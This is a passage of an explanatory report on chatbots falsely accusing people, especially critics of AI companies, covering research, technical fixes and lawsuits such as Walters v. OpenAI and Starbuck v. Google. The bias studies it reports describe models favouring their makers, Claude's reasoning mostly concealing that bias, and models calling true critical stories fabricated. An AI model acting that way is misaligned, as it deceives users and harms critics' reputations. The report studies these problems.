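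Blackburn pointed out that Gemini, Google's main chatbot, did not invent any allegations when asked the same question. She took this as proof that Google could have prevented the error. Gemini's answer also makes a deliberate attack on a critic less likely, since Google would have had more reason to put such an attack in its most widely used product. Blackburn accused the company of bias against conservatives as well. Someone could test both suspicions by asking Gemma the same question about all 100 senators, many times each, and comparing the answers by party and by how much each senator had criticized Google.

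### Do models defend their makers against critics?

No published test seems to have measured how language models describe named critics of AI companies, whether they criticize the model's own developer or a competitor. Buyl and colleagues compared descriptions of thousands of political figures, but did not study these critics. The closest studies, from 2025 and 2026, test whether models favour the companies that made them.

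Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies. They used 25 different prompts, such as whether the story was a reason to boycott the company, and had other models grade how favourable each answer was. A company's models might give mild answers about it simply because its scandals are minor, so the researchers also looked at how everyone else's models treated the same stories. With invented average scores on a five-point scale, the comparison works like this:

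| | Stories about company A | Stories about other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Company A's models | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Other companies' models | 3.1 | 2.9 |

Company A's models are 0.4 points more favorable to A than to its competitors. But other companies' models also favor A by 0.2 points, presumably because its scandals are less serious. The remaining 0.2 points are partiality. Finke and Casper's statistical model makes this kind of comparison while adjusting for the prompt and the grader. Its results range from −1 to 1, where 0 means no partiality.

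They found partiality of 0.148 for xAI, 0.082 for DeepSeek, 0.047 for Anthropic and 0.036 for OpenAI, and no clear evidence of it for Google, Meta or Alibaba. For each of the four companies with an effect, the newest model they tested was the least partial or tied for least partial. That may be real progress, or newer models may be better at recognising a test.

Four of the prompts asked whether the story's author was trustworthy and fair, was biased against the company, was biased in its favour, or treated it fairly. These come very close to asking about a critic. But the main results average over all 25 prompts, so they do not show whether models were harsher towards writers who had criticized the models' makers. Even if they were, the harsher answers might only be unfavourable opinions, not false accusations.

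A more worrying result for critics is that the Claude models' answers sometimes suggested that true stories might be fabricated. Using a keyword search, Finke and Casper found such wording in 22% of the models' answers about Anthropic and 9% of their answers about other companies. The search caught some answers by mistake, and some of the wording may have appeared because a story happened after the models' training ended. Still, when a chatbot describes a writer's accurate reporting as probably fake, it somewhat harms the writer's credibility, even if it never mentions their name.

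Developers can also directly change how a model treats criticism. Finke and Casper cite a statement by Igor Babuschkin, then xAI's head of engineering, about a change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. The change instructed Grok to leave out sources that mention Elon Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. An instruction like this hides critics' work without accusing them of anything, and it doesn't depend on any association in the training data.

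Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) tested a different effect of criticism in *Value Leakage* by showing models a tweet that criticized language models and tagged an AI company. They then asked how likely it was that any company would reach artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) by using language models. The right answer does not depend on which company the tweet tags, but Claude models gave answers that favoured Anthropic, and their written reasoning mostly did not disclose the bias. GPT models showed no bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google.

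The identity a model is given may matter as much as its training. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models preferred whichever company was connected with the identity researchers had assigned them. When the researchers told them they were a fictional model called Kingo, they preferred its fictional maker, Ramp AI. A test of how models describe critics should therefore include the real product's system prompt, because the same model might answer differently without it.

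Models could also be biased in favour of AI in general, not just one company. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) found that changing only a job's title to one related to AI raised models' salary estimates by about 10%. This doesn't show whether models also rate people who argue against AI less favourably.

Individual conversations can't replace a systematic test. *THREE AIs ADMIT ON AIR THEY PROTECT THEIR MAKERS* (Shalev, 2026) describes a live discussion in which Claude commented on Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic and warned about the dangers of AI. Claude called one of Coxon's proposals the weakest part of his argument, but also pointed out that Anthropic had made Claude and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Disagreeing with a critic's proposal doesn't state a false fact about the critic, and it isn't necessarily hostile. The admission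 in the title is also weak evidence, because a model that agrees it is biased may only be accepting what the host's question implied.

Finke and Casper's design could be used to test how models treat critics, with few changes. Testers could replace the news stories with named people who have criticized each company, then count false accusations and rate the tone separately. If Anthropic's models described Anthropic's critics more harshly than other models did, but not OpenAI's critics, that would be evidence of partiality. If all models made more false accusations about critics than about equally well-known supporters of AI, an association in the training data would be a more likely cause than partiality towards a company.

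### When coverage repeats the accusation

A critic who finds that a language model has falsely accused them has to decide whether to say so publicly. Press coverage may get the error corrected, but it also puts the critic's name beside the accusation on real web pages.

Suppose Aldersea's name is in 40 documents in a corpus, and none of them contains the word "fraud". A chatbot then falsely accuses him of fraud, and 60 articles report the error. The word is now in 60 of the 100 documents that contain his name. If 1% of all documents contain "fraud", its PMI with his name is log₂(0.6/0.01), or about 5.9 bits. This is nearly as high as the 6.3 bits between the invented court reporter's name and "convicted". All 60 articles make clear that Aldersea is innocent, but this doesn't lower the PMI, which depends only on how many documents contain his name, the word, or both.

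The effect on a chatbot depends on how it uses the articles. If it retrieves them when answering, they should usually help, because the model can read that the accusation is false. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, tested chatbots on false claims before and after publishing its own articles about those claims. For a fake Ryanair picture and a video with a false caption, every model that had made an error answered correctly afterwards. This may not hold for accusations against people, because these claims were about images and events, and professional fact checks are unusually explicit. When Jonathan Turley denied an accusation in an op-ed, Bing cited the op-ed as evidence for the accusation.

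The effect of training later models on the coverage is less certain. The wording of a claim seems to matter more than a separate warning, judging by Slocum and colleagues' disclaimers and Tian and Rizoiu's bushfire passages. A headline such as "Chatbot calls researcher a fraudster" is therefore probably riskier than "Researcher innocent of fraud that chatbot invented", although no one seems to have tested this with real news coverage.

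James Keene alleges that a false statement about a life sentence returned a year after he first complained, when his lawsuit had already received coverage. According to Bot Mutiny, one of Google's earlier answers allegedly described his name as referring to "a criminal, not a celebrity with a known net worth". The existing reports do not show whether the statement returned because of the feedback problem or because the original cause persisted.

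The problem also affects tone. Roose's article put the words "I hate Kevin Roose" on the web, and Longreads reprinted them. If a chatbot now produced the same sentence, it might be repeating his account of the earlier answer. That would make his original theory harder to test than it was in 2024.

### Who might rely on the answers

The harm from a false accusation depends on who reads it and whether they check it. An employer might ask a chatbot about an applicant, an editor about a possible contributor, or an event organizer about a speaker. They might not tell the person what they had read. In 2023 The New York Times reported that experts were worried recruiters could receive false information about job candidates, though this was a concern rather than a documented case.

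Powless (2026), in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*, reports the Canadian fiddler's claim that a Google AI Overview falsely listed him as a registered sex offender with convictions for sexual assault and for luring a child online. He sued in February 2026 and ended the lawsuit in July. An event organizer who believed the overview, as he describes it, could have had good reason to drop him. Nothing suggests that the error had anything to do with criticism of AI, but a critic who depends on speaking invitations could face similar consequences.

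Schaake recognised that her public profile protected her, because anyone could easily verify that she was not a terrorist. She was more concerned about people less able to prove who they are. A junior researcher who has criticized a large company may have no encyclopedia entry, and an employer may find the chatbot's answer before anything that contradicts it. Even an accurate description of the researcher as a critic could lose them a job at an AI company, and correcting the model's errors would not prevent that.

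The three best-known people here don't seem to have been deterred. Roose wrote another article about the hostile answers, Schaake called for independent oversight of companies like Meta, and Blackburn demanded that Google shut down its models until it could control them. But all three had large audiences and secure positions. If a graduate student decided not to publish a critical article for fear that a chatbot might later generate false claims about them, there would be no public record of that decision, so these cases can't show how often that happens.

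## Corrections, technical fixes and legal remedies

A person who complains about a chatbot's false accusation rarely learns what the company did in response. The company may have changed the model, changed which web pages the chatbot reads, or added a filter between the model and the user. Some of these fixes also remove true statements about the person.

### Blocks on names

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". They soon found other names with the same effect, including Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, the television journalist David Faber, Guido Scorza of Italy's data protection authority, and Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor who had called for controls on AI agents. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake, and it lifted the block on his name within days.

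OpenAI presumably blocked Hood's and Turley's names because ChatGPT had falsely accused them. No similar dispute involving Zittrain was publicly known, and no evidence connects the block on his name to his views on AI.

The block seems to have been a simple filter outside the model. Replies stopped mid-sentence, and developers using the same models through OpenAI's programming interface could still get the names. Such a filter cuts off any reply that contains a name on a list. It works whether an accusation comes from co-occurrence, guessing or a misread web page, so the company doesn't need to know the cause. But the model's weights stay the same, so the accusation can return through another spelling of the name or another product built on the same model.

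A block also hides the person's work. Suppose a company blocked the name of Corin Aldersea, the invented researcher who studied a chatbot that gave teenagers advice on self-harm. A student who asked the company's chatbot who had studied the subject would get an error message instead of his name, and an editor looking for a reviewer would not find him. Some users might conclude that the company was silencing a critic, even if Aldersea had asked for the block himself. The block would also hide anyone else called Corin Aldersea.

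It is unclear how long these blocks last. Nobody appears to have published a test of the whole 2024 list on current versions of ChatGPT, so OpenAI may or may not have lifted the remaining blocks. Martin Bernklau's name was supposedly blocked on Copilot in 2024, but a user in the United States still got an answer about him.

A company could instead block only replies that combine the name with the accusation. For the invented court reporter Ilse Varnholt, the filter might look for her name near "embezzled". This would block the false sentence "Varnholt embezzled the money", but also "Varnholt reported that the accountant had embezzled the money". To allow the second sentence, the filter would have to tell who did what, and GPT-4 made many mistakes on a similar task when Gligorić and colleagues tested it.

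### Why one sentence is hard to delete

Deleting a false sentence from a model would be better than hiding it, but the model usually doesn't store it as a separate sentence that can be deleted. The weights that make "embezzled" likely after Varnholt's name also help the model write about other people and other crimes.

Developers could remove the documents behind the error and retrain the model, but for a leading model this would take months and a great deal of money. In a role reversal, the documents may be accurate. Removing Varnholt's court reports to correct the model's error would delete the evidence of her career from the training data.

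Further training on a correction takes less compute, but it could backfire. When Zhang, Li and Wu trained models on plain statements, the word "not" had little effect. By analogy, training a model on "Varnholt did not embezzle the money" might strengthen the link between her name and the crime, though nobody seems to have tested this with accusations.

Researchers have also tried to edit single facts by changing the few weights that matter most for them. Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, used such methods to delete facts from GPT-J, then tried to recover them from traces in the model's inner layers or by rephrasing the question. They counted an attempt as successful if the deleted answer was among a small set of candidates, and 38% of attempts succeeded. GPT-J is small and old, and ordinary users don't try as hard as an attacker. Still, a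 developer who checks only the original question could easily miss that the model can still produce an accusation.

Developers also have to repeat any correction to the weights, because the next model is trained anew on much the same web pages.

### Retrieval with cited sources

Retrieval does not change a model's weights. It reduced errors in OpenAI's tests of biographies. Links let users check the answer, but a link is useful only if the page supports the sentence beside it. In the Munich case about two publishers, both of Google's AI Overviews cited a law firm's article first. That article did not mention the publishers, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*.

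The Munich court observed that Google could have checked its Overviews against their own sources without contacting anyone. A second program could do this by testing whether the cited page supports each sentence. It would have caught the error in the publishers' case easily, because their names were missing from the page. A role reversal is harder to catch because the page contains both the reporter's name and the crime, so the program would have to detect that the sentence misstates the relation between them.

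Retrieval also works better for people who already have an accurate page about themselves. Varnholt could ask her newspaper for a staff profile that states her job. A private person would have to publish details of their life for the chatbot to retrieve, just to correct an error somebody else made.

### Training a model to abstain

A developer can train a model to say that it does not know. OpenAI published a comparison of two of its models in 2025, alongside the work by Kalai and colleagues on why models guess. The test consisted of short factual questions:

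| | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong answers | 75% | 26% |
| No answer | 1% | 52% |

The newer model gave about a third as many wrong answers and almost as many right ones. When it answered, it was still wrong 54% of the time (26 out of 48), so abstaining reduced the number of errors, but the answers it did give were not very reliable. Both models are now out of date, and the questions did not ask for accusations.

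Little is lost when a model abstains from answering about an unknown person. Abstention would stop the chatbot from describing Varnholt as a criminal, but it might also stop it from describing her as a reporter. This is milder than a block, because the model can still use a page about her when it finds one. Abstention also depends on the model having low confidence in its answer, and Wang and colleagues found that a strong association can lead a model to give a false answer with high confidence.

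### Weakening the association in training

Kang and Choi tried to reduce co-occurrence bias by removing the examples in which subject and answer appeared together most often from a finetuning set, so that a model could not do well by following word counts. This "debiased" finetuning helped the models recall rare facts that were in the set, but not other rare facts.

A developer could finetune a model on the correct roles of a thousand court reporters, but this would probably not help any other court reporter, which is a serious limitation for people at risk of false accusations. The developer would also have to know who needed a correction, and people ask for one only after they have found an error.

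Training on indirect text might do more, because it gave Zhang, Li and Wu's models facts they could use in reasoning. For Varnholt, such a text could say that every court reporter in the building has a green badge, every defendant has a red one, and Varnholt's badge is green. A model that learned this properly should be able to infer that she was not the defendant. However, someone would have to write and check such texts for each person, and the texts would add more personal information to the training data.

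### Decoding that gives the rare word more weight

Zhang, Li and colleagues, who formulated the law of knowledge overshadowing, also proposed CoDA ("contrastive decoding to amplify overshadowed knowledge"), a remedy that requires no training. It changes how the software chooses each word of an answer.

The software runs the model twice, once on the full prompt X and once on a version X′ that hides a word which may be overshadowed. In simplified form, each possible next word y then gets the score

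score(y) = log P(y | X) − log P(y | X′)

A word scores highly if the hidden part of the prompt made it more likely. Take the prompt "The manager who reported the bribes was later", and suppose that the software hides "reported". With invented probabilities and natural logarithms, the result could be:

| Next word | Probability with "reported" | Probability without it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| convicted | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.41 |
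| thanked | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1.39 |

An ordinary program that picks the most probable word would write "convicted", while CoDA would choose "thanked". CoDA considers only words that were reasonably probable to begin with, because otherwise the formula could select an absurd word whose probability had risen from almost nothing.

Zhang and colleagues reported gains of 27.9% over ordinary decoding on their own test of overshadowing. The gains were 13.1% on MemoTrap, which tests whether a model can depart from a memorised phrase, and 18.3% on NQ-Swap, which gives the model a passage that contradicts what it has learned.

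CoDA doesn't disadvantage the accused person, because it hides none of their work. But it needs a word in the prompt that states their role, so it could help when a chatbot reads an article about a whistleblower but would do little for a question that gives only the person's name. The developer also has to pay for the extra computation. None of these tests involved an accusation against a real person.

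### The accuracy duty and Arve Hjalmar Holmen

In Europe, a person's right to a correction comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also applies in Norway. Article 5(1)(d) requires organisations that process personal data to keep it accurate and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay.

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, who were found dead in a pond near their home in Trondheim. It also said he had tried to kill a third son and was serving 21 years in prison. Nobody had ever accused him of a crime, and there was no real crime behind the story, so this was not a role reversal. Yet ChatGPT had his home town and the number of his sons right, and the age gap was close to the real one, according to noyb's *Complaint*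 (2025). The Vienna-based privacy organisation noyb filed the complaint for him in Norway on 20 March 2025.

Holmen had complained to OpenAI and received a standard reply. noyb asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and fine-tune the model to give accurate answers about him. noyb also asked for a temporary limit on processing his data and suggested a fine.

OpenAI warns users that its output may be inaccurate, which it attributes to the probabilistic nature of machine learning. The complaint treats this warning as an admission that the model cannot meet the accuracy duty. In remarks reprinted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Norway*, one of noyb's lawyers objects that a company cannot spread false information and then add a small note that it may be untrue. But the law requires only reasonable steps. A company could argue that it has met this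 standard if it works to reduce errors, offers web search and warns users that errors remain. OpenAI's compliance may depend on whether it could reasonably have done more after Holmen complained.

*When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (Jansen, October 2026) raised the prior question of whether the GDPR applies to invented statements. The GDPR covers only personal data, and an invented statement might not count if it reads as fiction. A short story that gives a murderer Holmen's name is different from an answer to "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" that includes his home town. A role reversal would probably count, because it is presented as fact and usually contains many true details about the person.

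In late November 2026, twenty months after filing its complaint, noyb still listed the case as pending. It had argued that Norway could handle the complaint because OpenAI's small Dublin office made no real decisions about ChatGPT, but Ireland's Data Protection Commission became the lead authority. In the complaint, noyb acknowledges that ChatGPT had since gained web search, which may have made the false story less likely to recur.

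If OpenAI still has the limits it described in an earlier case, an order to remove a false statement about Holmen could end in a block on his name. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* concerns a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT got wrong. OpenAI had told him that it could not correct the date, and that it could block the information only by filtering out everything about him. That complaint was also still pending when noyb last updated its status, over a year and a half after filing.

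One advantage of the GDPR for researchers and activists is that they do not have to prove that the company meant harm, that a reader believed the statement or that they lost money. Breaches can lead to fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

### *Walters v. OpenAI*

American claimants usually have to rely on defamation law, which requires them to prove more. The details vary by state, but a claimant generally has to show that a false and damaging statement about them reached someone else, that the publisher was at fault, and that the statement caused harm.

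In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation. The summary said that Mark Walters, an American radio host who campaigns for gun rights, was accused of embezzling from the foundation, but the lawsuit had nothing to do with him. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia, and on 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company without a trial. *AI one year on what Walters v OpenAI tells us* (Tedone, 2026) explains that she gave three reasons, each sufficient on its own.

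One ground for the ruling was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. He had seen ChatGPT's warnings and knew that it sometimes made things up. The lawsuit he asked it about was also more recent than the model's training data. Within 90 minutes he had established that the accusation was false, according to Eric Goldman's blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*.

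Cason also found that Walters had not proved fault. According to ABA Journal, his lawyer argued that a prudent person would not release a system that makes up false statements about others. Cason replied that a publisher is not negligent merely because it knows it can make mistakes. Otherwise, she reasoned, no company could operate a language model without paying for every error, however careful it had been. An expert for OpenAI described the company's efforts to reduce errors as industry-leading, and Walters did not call anyone to rebut this.

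The remaining reason was that Walters had admitted suffering no actual loss. He could not obtain punitive damages either, because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction.

OpenAI's supporters and critics interpret the decision differently. Gibson Dunn, OpenAI's law firm, says it will guide later cases. AEI, an American think tank, argues that it rewards companies for disclosing their products' faults. Goldman, a law professor, thinks the case was too weak to settle much. He also points out that if OpenAI's own practices define the industry standard, OpenAI will nearly always meet it, while smaller companies may not. This objection seems fair because a standard that the leading company sets for itself is a poor test of whether it was careful.

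The Walters ruling would not necessarily protect OpenAI against a lawsuit by someone like Aldersea. If an employer with no experience of chatbots believed an accusation and withdrew a job offer, the reader and the loss would differ from those in Walters. Aldersea would still have to find out what the employer had read, which may be the hardest part.

### *Starbuck v. Google*

The activist Robby Starbuck has got further than Walters, though his case has passed only an early stage. On 24 July, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss his claim in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). She considered only whether Starbuck could possibly win. As in James Keene's case, the decision rests on allegations that nobody has yet tested.

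Starbuck, a conservative who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, lists 22 statements that Google's AI allegedly made between 14 August and 17 October 2025. They include claims that several women had accused him of sexual assault, that he had taken part in the Capitol riot, and that he had shot a man in the leg. He says all of them are false and that the AI invented sources for its claims. Google has not argued in its motion that any of them are true.

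Google told the court that Starbuck had deliberately misused its tools to produce the statements and had not named anyone who was misled, according to Brittain (2025) in *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit*. Starbuck's lawyer called this "victim blaming". ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says* quotes a Google spokesperson as saying that most of the allegations concerned hallucinations by Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, and that the company had dealt with them in 2023. However, the 22 statements in the claim all date from 2025.

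Google's point about prompts is reasonable. A chatbot's answer to "Who is Robby Starbuck?" is much stronger evidence of a false association than an accusation that a user worked hard to obtain. The court will need the full conversations to decide which happened.

Starbuck also has to show that the statements reached other people. He says two people approached him about accusations they had seen, but he has not named them. He also relies on alleged output from the AI stating that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Adams accepted that this was possible, but it is very weak evidence, because a language model does not normally have access to records of other users' conversations and could have made up the number as easily as the accusations. The same is true of the alleged output stating that Google had deliberately biased it against him. If the case continues, Google's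 records should be much better evidence.

### Fame, fault and notice

Because the parties agree for now that Starbuck is a public figure, he must eventually prove "actual malice" (knowing or reckless falsehood) by clear and convincing evidence. In most US states, a private person only has to prove negligence. Walters failed to prove either actual malice or negligence.

Activists will often count as public figures, at least on the subject of their campaigns, but researchers are less certain to. In *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979), a scientist sued a senator who had mocked his publicly funded research on aggression in monkeys. The US Supreme Court held that the scientist was not a public figure, because his papers had reached only a small professional audience and the senator could not make him one by attacking him. By this reasoning, Aldersea might be a private person if he had only published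 in journals. If he had gone on television to demand that the company withdraw its chatbot, he would probably be a public figure on that issue. Speaking out can therefore make it harder for critics to win a claim about the subject on which they are most likely to face a false association.

Actual malice is an awkward standard for a language model. No employee normally reads a chatbot's answer before the user does, so nobody at the company knows at that moment that it is false. After a complaint, however, the company can no longer say that it was unaware of the problem.

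In December 2023 and February 2024, Starbuck wrote publicly to Google about false statements. One employee corresponded with him, then told him she had failed to help and had resigned. He sent formal letters on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before the first of the 22 statements. Adams treated the letters as an important difference from the Walters case, in which there was no evidence that anyone at OpenAI had reason to expect the false answer.

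Notifying the company may still not be enough. The claimant has to show that the people responsible for the publication knew it was false, and Google argued that the letters had gone to its legal department, not to anyone shown to control the AI. Adams would not assume that the lawyers had no part in policing the AI, but she also did not know what the letters said. If they complained about one false accusation and the model then generated a different one, it is debatable whether Google knew that the second was false. A person who complains therefore has a stronger case if they list the exact statements and keep a copy of the complaint.

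Google also objected that Starbuck had not explained how it could have fixed the problem, but Adams did not require him to at this stage. The name blocks of 2024 show that a company can at least stop a chatbot from discussing somebody, and a jury might reasonably ask why Google did not do the same. This gives companies an unwelcome incentive to remove people who complain from chatbot answers altogether, since that may be the cheapest way to avoid liability.

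The legal effect of disclaimers is unsettled. They helped OpenAI against Walters, partly because Riehl had read them and knew from experience that they were justified. Google has also relied on disclaimers in an Illinois case over AI Overviews, according to Mealey's report *Google* (2026). Judge Adams declined to consider Google's disclaimers because she had no evidence of what they contained or who had seen them. If a general warning always defeated such claims, hardly anyone could win one, however serious the accusation.

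Starbuck's earlier lawsuit against Meta did not resolve these questions. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) says he dropped it, while ABA Journal says it settled, and both can be true. As of early December 2026, no American court appears to have awarded damages for a false statement by a language model.

### Injunctions in Germany

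German courts have been more favourable to claimants, although their main decision is preliminary. In the publishers' case, the Munich court treated Google's AI Overviews as Google's own statements. On 28 May 2026, it prohibited Google from repeating most of the false claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation.

German law had long treated search engines as intermediaries, liable only after somebody told them about an obvious infringement. The Munich court gave several reasons for not extending this rule to AI Overviews. The overviews gave newly written answers to the query and contained claims that were in none of the linked pages. The victims could not sue the owners of those pages, who had never made the claims, so nobody would be responsible if Google was not.

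Google argued that informed users know AI can be wrong and can check the links. The court replied that a casual reader may accept a self-contained answer without checking it, and that the feature would be much less useful if people had to verify every answer. This is nearly the opposite of the reasoning in the Walters case, but Cason was considering one journalist who knew ChatGPT's faults, while the Munich court was considering the general public.

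The publishers did not have to prove actual malice. Google had to show that any factual claims damaging their reputation were true. The publishers had notified Google by letter and email on 2 February 2026. Google said it could not process the email and referred them to an online form. Eight days later, a search still produced a similar text.

The court rejected two of the publishers' requests. One was to prohibit the claim that they sold subscriptions unethically. Neither Overview contained those words, and the court held that it could not prohibit a conclusion that readers merely might draw. Varnholt might therefore have more difficulty if a chatbot listed her among "people involved in the hospital embezzlement scandal" than if it called her an embezzler, because she would have to show that readers could hardly avoid concluding that she was one.

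The search term may have contributed to the Overviews. According to UTS (2026), Google's autocomplete suggested adding "scam" to the publishers' names. A user who accepted the suggestion was searching with a loaded word that Google had supplied.

*Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that Google planned to appeal. Other German courts have reached compatible conclusions on different legal grounds. In September 2025, a Hamburg court applied personality rights to a claim that a chatbot had made up, and a Frankfurt court accepted in principle that a false AI Overview could break competition law. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees these rulings as converging and notes that a related competition-law case from Hamm can go to the Federal Court of Justice, whose judgment would carry much more weight than those of the regional courts.

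These decisions came too late to help Bernklau in 2024, when prosecutors rejected his complaint because no real person had written the accusations. The Munich court's approach would give a reporter in his position a better argument, since it treats the company as the speaker. Google told that court that an update had removed the false texts, but the court found that this did not rule out their return. A company that cannot guarantee what its model will write and faces a fine for each repetition has a strong reason to show no AI answer about the person.
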